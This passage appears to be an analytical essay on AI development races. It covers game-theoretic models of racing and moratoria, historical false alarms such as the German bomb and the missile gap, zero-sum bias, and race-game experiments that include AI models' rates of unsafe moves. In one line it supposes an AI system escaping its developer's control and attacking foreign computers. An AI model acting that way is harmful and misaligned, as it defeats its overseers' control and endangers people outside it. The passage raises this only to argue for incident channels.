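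The contest matters less if the technology is safer. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20 percent when second, and 44 percent on average. If that chance is below about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for others' losses are enough to explain the assumed speed without any contest. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so their estimates should be lower than the number the model needs.

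The common rule also produces the extreme result that laboratories spend only 0.06 percent of their computing on research, which is close to stopping. They accept this partly because the model leaves income from customers out of their payoff, and waiting reduces that payoff by only 3 percent a year. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

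### Why the White House Accord leaves the pace unchanged

On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

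Audits don't slow the race in Gan's model, because each laboratory gains as much as before from arriving early. They might still make the race safer by pushing laboratories to do more safety research. Gan tests this by raising the share of computing that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the laboratories also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing, because speed is now less dangerous. Devoting the same share to safety under a common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4 percent.

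This is a prediction about incentives, and Gan doesn't model the audits themselves. An auditor could still slow a company down by persuading it to delay a dangerous model, even if the company stood to gain by hurrying. But making the accord's promises legally binding would not change Gan's result, because each company would still be free to choose its speed.

### When rivals would choose to slow down

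In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of a safety standard, which improves at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

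Suppose the risk of disaster beyond the standard is a constant λ per year, and the firms start level with each other and with the standard. They can't sustain a slowdown if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), and racing regardless of what happens is no longer a stable strategy if λ is above (1 − g)α. Between these limits, both racing and a slowdown are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If g is 0.5, α is 0.4 and β is 0.3, the limits are 5 and 20 percent a year.

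A larger β lowers the first limit. Firms that profit mainly at each other's expense gain little when both race, so a smaller danger is enough to make a joint slowdown worthwhile. Firms can therefore still hold back when the prize for getting ahead is large, if each can see the other's progress and respond.

Secrecy makes this harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't punish a rival for speeding up, so they mostly use what they know to judge when cutting corners is worthwhile. The AI laboratories can adjust from month to month, so the newer model is a better guide to their behavior. They also use their best AI systems internally for months before selling them, and that kind of delay makes cheating attractive.

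### When countries would choose to stop

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two countries deciding whether to join a moratorium on superintelligence. A safe win is again worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control harms both countries by an amount C. A country that races has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins, while a country that pauses has none.

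Suppose two equally capable countries are in a winner-take-all race (W = 1), and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2). At the level of technological uncertainty in the paper's main example, racing against a country that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

| This country | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
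| Races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each country does best by doing what the other does, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The next table gives the values of C at which a country would switch its choice, for different values of W.

| Winner's advantage, W | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C of at least 1.59 | C of at least 8.86 |
| 0.5 | C of at least 0.29 | C of at least 3.93 |
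| 0.2 | Any C | C of at least 0.97 |

Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.2 makes a country willing to stop on its own at about a ninth of the danger otherwise required. Governments that can't agree on how dangerous the technology is might therefore still make a moratorium possible by agreeing to share its benefits.

A gap in capability can also prevent a moratorium. Suppose one country would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike, with W at 1 and C at 2. The leader prefers to pause regardless of what its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The follower prefers to race, because caution would leave it with almost no chance of winning. In the patent models, a follower this far behind gives up because it has to pay for its own research. Here, racing adds no expense for the follower, only a greater danger that it shares with the leader.

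"Pausing" in this model means developing the technology with full precautions, since one country still wins safely when both pause. If pausing meant that nobody built the technology, the countries would have to compare racing with the status quo, and the thresholds would depend on how satisfied they are with it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when developers deploy. Suppose that AGI is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy and has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. If the follower gets nothing, the leader can expect 50 − 500 − 10, or −460, and the follower can expect −500. Leading is better by 40, and this gap would be the same if each side lost a million, because the disaster hurts both equally.

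The result assumes that if this developer waits, the rival will deploy immediately and just as dangerously, so waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster. In the other models, restraint lowers the danger, so a larger disaster is a stronger reason to hold back. Sharing the prize helps under either assumption. If the follower gets nothing, deploying first is the better choice once AGI is worth more than 20, but if the follower gets a 40 percent share, that threshold rises to 100.

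### The prize is an input

None of these models shows that a technology offers a large prize for winning. Loury's V and Armstrong's e are numbers the modeller chooses. Gan assumes the size of the prize and infers from an assumed speed how much a head start helps. Roussel and colleagues try several values of W but have no data for choosing among them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts the follower's share near zero on the expectation that the first AGI will dominate every field. Whether it would depends on how long the lead lasts and what the leader can do with it.

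We also cannot infer the actual prize from how hard developers race, because each developer acts on the V and L it expects. A laboratory that wrongly believes the loser will get nothing will work just as fast, and cut as many corners, as one that correctly believes it.

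## When rivals believe in a single prize that is not there

Two developers can race for a single prize that does not exist, even if neither believes in it, as long as each suspects that the other does. To understand such a race, we need to know what the winner and the loser would really get, what each developer expects them to get, and what each thinks the other expects.

### A race that nobody wants

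Suppose that two countries must each decide whether to race for a technology or hold back. The table shows what a country gets.

| This country | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Races | 3 | 2 |

Getting ahead is not worth the trouble here, because a country that races alone gets 3 and would have had 4 if both had held back. But a country that holds back alone gets nothing. If q is the chance that the rival races, holding back brings 4(1 − q) on average and racing brings 3(1 − q) + 2q. Racing is better when

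3(1 − q) + 2q > 4(1 − q),

or when q is greater than 1/3.

A government that believes in a single prize, and thinks that racing alone is worth 10, will race whatever its rival does. Even if neither country has such a government, both will race if each sees a 40 percent chance that the other does. Each then gets 2 instead of 4, although neither is wrong about the technology. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

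A weaker suspicion can have the same effect. Suppose each country sees a 25 percent chance that the other believes in the prize. It will hold back as long as it trusts a government without that belief to hold back too. But if it sees more than a one in nine chance that such a government would race out of fear, the total chance that its rival will race exceeds one third, and it races too.

Once one country races, the other may misread the reason. Suppose a country sees a 10 percent chance that its rival believes in the prize, and a 20 percent chance that a rival without that belief would race out of fear. The overall chance that the rival will race is 28 percent, so the country holds back. Then it learns that its rival has started a crash programme. The chance that the rival is a believer rises to 0.10/0.28, or 36 percent. If a rival without the belief makes a fresh decision each time, the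 chance that the rival will race again is now 49 percent, and the country starts racing as well. If the country forgets that fear could also explain the programme, it will feel certain that its rival believes in the prize.

### The race against a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that an extremely powerful new type of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on it. Fear of a German bomb drove the early American effort. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) traces how long that fear outlasted the evidence for it.

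The fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German project, but he assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and might have started earlier. The assumption was reasonable, but it also strengthened his case for speeding up his own work.

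At about the same time, Germany decided against a crash programme. Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how some German physicists worried about an American bomb. But German officials overestimated the difficulty of building one. They expected it to take too long to affect the war, needed the workers and materials elsewhere, and thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Germany kept a small research programme on reactors at a time when the Americans were overestimating the Germans.

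By the end of 1943, British intelligence had correctly concluded that a German bomb was unlikely. It had a spy at a German scientific publisher, could easily follow the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need. The British passed this on to General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project. In January 1944 Groves replied that he agreed, but could not treat the conclusion as final while any evidence pointed the other way.

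Others at the top were already less worried. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he told them that the United States had been in a race. That November the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was following the Allied armies through Europe to inspect laboratories and papers, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have accepted this fully only in the spring of 1945, after the Allies had captured the German scientists and their equipment.

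By then the United States had another use for the bomb. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that planning to use it against Japan would change the emphasis of the programme. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when he learned there was no German bomb to deter. In a 1985 article, Rotblat recalled that most of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers.

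The scientists' original decision was sensible. A German monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster, so even a small chance of one justified a race, and nobody could rule it out in 1942. They were right about the bomb's value but misjudged the German effort. Groves made a different mistake. He demanded a degree of certainty that only victory could provide, so the project had no way to stop when its original purpose disappeared.

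Without the fear of Germany, the United States would probably have built the bomb later, but how much later is guesswork. The Soviet Union copied much of the American work, so it might have been later too.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, Bird and Bird attribute the resulting scare over a "missile gap" to Soviet secrecy and boasting, scarce intelligence and biased analysis.

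The analysts had recently made a similar mistake about bombers. According to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted by Bird and Bird, the air force assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American cities and military bases. American studies showed this would take about 500 bombers, so the air force readily believed the Soviets were building that many. It also assumed that the Moscow factory made its bombers in batches of ten.

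Ed Proctor, a CIA economist, had his staff study photographs of the bombers' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making the bombers in batches of five, so the official estimate was about twice what it should have been. The air force answered that the missing numbers proved nothing, because the CIA might not have seen those aircraft.

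Missiles were harder to count. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. He was bluffing, but even Proctor accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. The table's 1960 estimates come from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later ones come from the September 1961 intelligence estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

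| Who made the estimate | When | Soviet missiles ready in 1961 | Soviet missiles ready in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force | 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and navy | 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air force, dissenting | September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| The other agencies | September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |

The air force, which would operate most of the American missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures for Soviet missiles. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, but even these were too high. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Soviets had exactly four missiles in 1961, when the United States had about 40. The official estimate had an upper limit of 25, which still put the United States ahead.

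Better evidence had arrived gradually. American U-2 spy planes photographed the Soviet test sites but not most of the places where missiles might be deployed. President Dwight Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the scare, partly because of Soviet protests. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

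John F. Kennedy had made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. The head of the CIA briefed him on the conflicting estimates in July 1960, according to Military Wiki. In January 1961 Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, looked through the satellite photographs himself and found no missile sites. That spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing.

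The American build-up continued anyway. After Sputnik the government had started or accelerated about a dozen weapons programmes at once, and by then these had supporters in Congress, industry and the armed forces. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union was building up its own force by the mid-1960s and overtook the American total around the end of the decade. The false belief in a missile gap may have helped cause this race, although the Soviets had other reasons to want more missiles, including their retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962.

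### Why other people's gains look like losses

Psychologists have found that people tend to see a fixed prize where there isn't one. In *Zero-sum bias*, Daniel Meegan (2010) tested students at a university that graded work against a fixed standard, so everyone could get a high grade. He showed them the grades that most of a class had already received for a presentation and asked them to predict the next grade. When many of the earlier grades were high, more students predicted a low one, as if the high grades were running out. Seeing many low grades did not lead them to expect a high one.

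People even see losers in ordinary trade. In *Win-win denial* (2022), Samuel Johnson, Jiewen Zhang and Frank Keil asked participants whether each party to a simple purchase was better off afterwards. Participants often said the buyer was not, even though the buyer had chosen to buy.

The most relevant finding for a race is that people are more likely to think others succeed at their expense than to think they succeed at the expense of others (Russell Roberts and Shai Davidai, *The Psychology of Asymmetric Zero-Sum Beliefs*, 2022). This bias held for countries as well as for colleagues and political parties, and it disappeared when the researchers reassured people about their own side's strengths. A country that thinks this way will regard its own AI programme as harmless and its rival's as a threat.

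The bias can make people greatly overestimate the prize spread. Suppose the winner of a race gets 100 and the loser gets 80, because the technology diffuses. Someone who assumes that a rival's gain of 100 must mean a loss of 100 for them will put the loser's payoff at −100 and the spread at 200, when it is really 20.

These experiments mostly tested students and members of the public, whereas governments have specialists to correct such errors. But specialists can also be wrong, as the air force's were when they counted missiles that did not exist.

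### Development races in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race game. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 in a tie. A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent for someone who always played Unsafe, depending on the version of the game, and proportionately lower for someone who played it less often.

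Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect 61 each at the lowest level of risk, but only 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest. But one Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even at the highest level of risk, a player who made one such move in a nine-round race had only a 10 percent chance of a setback and could expect 99 points.

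The players did not behave more safely when the risk rose from 60 to 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. They did react to each other. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next by about 80 percent. When both had just played Safe, each step that a player was ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

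*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how often seven AI models and the human players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds of the same game.

| Player | Share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Each model behaved fairly consistently, while the humans ranged from very cautious to very reckless. When the instructions described the executive of a model's company as a risk-taker rather than very cautious, the share of Unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. We should not read these results as the models' considered views about racing. A small model tested separately recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the game only 37 percent of the time and the expected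 payoff only 17 percent of the time.

In both studies the winner took the whole prize and the players knew it, so neither measured the effect of a false belief. Pham and colleagues wrote instructions saying that rival firms could gain only at each other's expense, but the results they report are for attitudes to risk. A direct test would give players the same game but tell them different things about what the loser gets. The human results suggest how a false alarm could spread, since a single Unsafe move makes the rival more likely to play Unsafe in response.

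### What governments and companies say about AI

In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause AI development because China would not. If China pulled ahead, he added, "then nothing else matters", as Axios reported. The first claim is about what the rival will do and the second is about what the loser will get, so either could be wrong even if the other is right.

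American companies have used the fear of China too. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the Senate that regulation could slow American industry and let China or another country move faster. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. According to an essay by Mateusz, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI.

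Mateusz breaks the case for such a programme into four claims: AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, it would be good for the United States to have it, the United States could get it soon enough to justify the cost, and trying would still be the best policy after rivals reacted. Advocates usually argue for the last claim and take the others for granted. If the third claim is false, a race could leave both countries with dangerous new weapons and neither with a decisive lead. Mateusz judged in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to lead in AI but was mostly interested in particular applications. An American crash programme might persuade it to start its own.

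In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that just talking about a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in the title of a 2025 paper, calling the supposed contest between the United States and China *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. "Fiction" better describes the claim that China's government has committed itself to a race for world domination than the competition between companies. DeepSeek has said openly that it wants to build AGI, and Chinese developers are only months behind American ones.

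Many people inside the leading American companies dislike the race. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing "at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. That week, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. These companies may be racing because they expect their rivals to race, as in the two-country game, rather than because they think the loser will get nothing. But they also earn a great deal by continuing. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite.

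After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, referred to keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this.

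These statements are weak evidence that either country will hold back, because a government that planned to race could make them too. The incident channel may be more useful. If an AI system escapes its developer's control and attacks foreign computers, for example, a quick explanation could keep the other government from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack.

### The belief may be correct

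People who fear a single prize can answer that we can learn little about AI from the German bomb and the missile gap. In both cases the rival was doing less than the Americans feared, whereas Chinese companies are building advanced AI. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. He thinks the best models, the most computing power and the most talented researchers will help decide which of them dominates the world. He also thinks other countries can get most of what they need by using models developed elsewhere.

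Späth's strongest evidence is that in February 2026 an American military system that used Anthropic's Claude helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. This shows that AI can be very valuable in war, but not that the second-best AI would be nearly useless. Späth himself observes that open models usually catch up with the best ones within months, so his claim about the two superpowers depends on what a country could do with a lead of a few months.

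A government does not have to be sure of the prize for racing to make sense. In the two-country game, suppose there is a probability p that the prize is real, and that a country which then holds back alone loses 50 instead of merely getting nothing. Racing is now the better choice when q is greater than

1/(3 + 50p).

If the prize is certainly imaginary, the threshold is one in three, as before. It falls to one in eight if there is a 10 percent chance that the prize is real, and to one in 28 if the chance is 50 percent. So it is not enough for critics to show that a single prize is unlikely.

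A government that takes a small chance of subjugation seriously should take a comparable chance of disaster from racing just as seriously. Suppose a race between the two countries also carries an expected loss of 5 for each, perhaps because they might lose control of the technology. With a 10 percent chance that the prize is real, the threshold goes back up to one third. If the expected loss is greater than 7, a country should hold back even when its rival is certain to race.

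Trust can also be a mistake. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and signed a treaty banning them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed too, and the Americans believed that it had stopped its own programme. But it then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating.

### How the belief can enlarge the prize

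Suppose the winner gets 100, and the loser gets 80 only because the technology diffuses. A leader who expects a single winner will try to stop the diffusion through secrecy, export controls and refusing to sell. If these measures cut the loser's payoff to 50, the spread grows from 20 to 50, and both sides have more reason to race. In the raffle model of pure rivalry, their total spending would rise from 10 to 25.

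The leader's precautions also change what the follower believes. A country that cannot buy chips or use the best models may reasonably conclude that the leader intends to hold it back, and start building its own. If it responds by withholding raw materials or stealing designs, the leader will take this as proof that the restrictions were necessary. Each government can then point to real hostile acts by the other, whether or not the technology was winner-take-all when the rivalry began.

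Smaller countries could also be drawn into the race. Späth argues that they need not join it, but this depends on good open models remaining available. If the leading companies and governments stop others from copying their models, a country without its own may lose access to advanced AI altogether and will have a stronger reason to compete.

Secrecy can keep a follower poorer or weaker, but it cannot disarm the follower's nuclear missiles. Export controls may also make the follower more self-sufficient, which would eventually raise its payoff again. A shared belief in a single prize is therefore more likely to produce a wider gap and a more hostile rival than the total victory both sides had in mind.

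### What could correct a false belief

Evidence about a rival's activity can help even when it is incomplete. The agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet missile force in September 1961, when they had good coverage of only a little over half of the likeliest areas. Bird and Bird write that only photographs of every possible launch site could prove that the Soviet Union had no large missile force, but partial coverage can make one very unlikely. Suppose the 200 missiles the air force expected had been at 25 sites with eight missiles each, scattered at random over those areas. The chance that photographs of half the area would miss every site is 0.5²⁵, or about one in 33 million. With only two sites, the chance would have been one in four.

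Checking on AI is more like looking for two sites than for 25, because a single secret project could matter a great deal. An outsider with satellite images and chip trade records could probably rule out a programme several times larger than anyone has announced. But photographs of a known data centre's roof would not reveal a secret project inside. To find one, inspectors would need access to records of how the owner was using the chips.

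It also matters who interprets the evidence. Proctor's team corrected the bomber estimate partly because the CIA was not seeking money for bombers. For AI, governments could ask people who would gain nothing from a larger programme to estimate how far ahead a rival is and what second place would be worth. Project leaders could also state in advance what evidence would make them slow down, which Groves never did.

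*Paying attention to a rival's fears* requires more than photographs, which cannot show what another government believes. A government can reassure its rival by letting inspectors in or giving up something it would need in a race, because these steps would set back a country that secretly planned to race. Publicly exposing a rival's weakness may do harm. In October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. This ended the public argument about the missile gap, but it also exposed Khrushchev's bluff. The following year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his lack of intercontinental ones.

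*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* proposes that governments prepare plans for cooperation now, even if they keep competing for the time being. It argues that uncertainty about who would win an AI race will eventually push rivals towards defensive weapons and mutual inspection, and that AI could help to design both. This may be too hopeful, because uncertainty also kept Groves going. But preparing plans takes few resources compared with racing, and a government that changes its mind late will have little time to write them.
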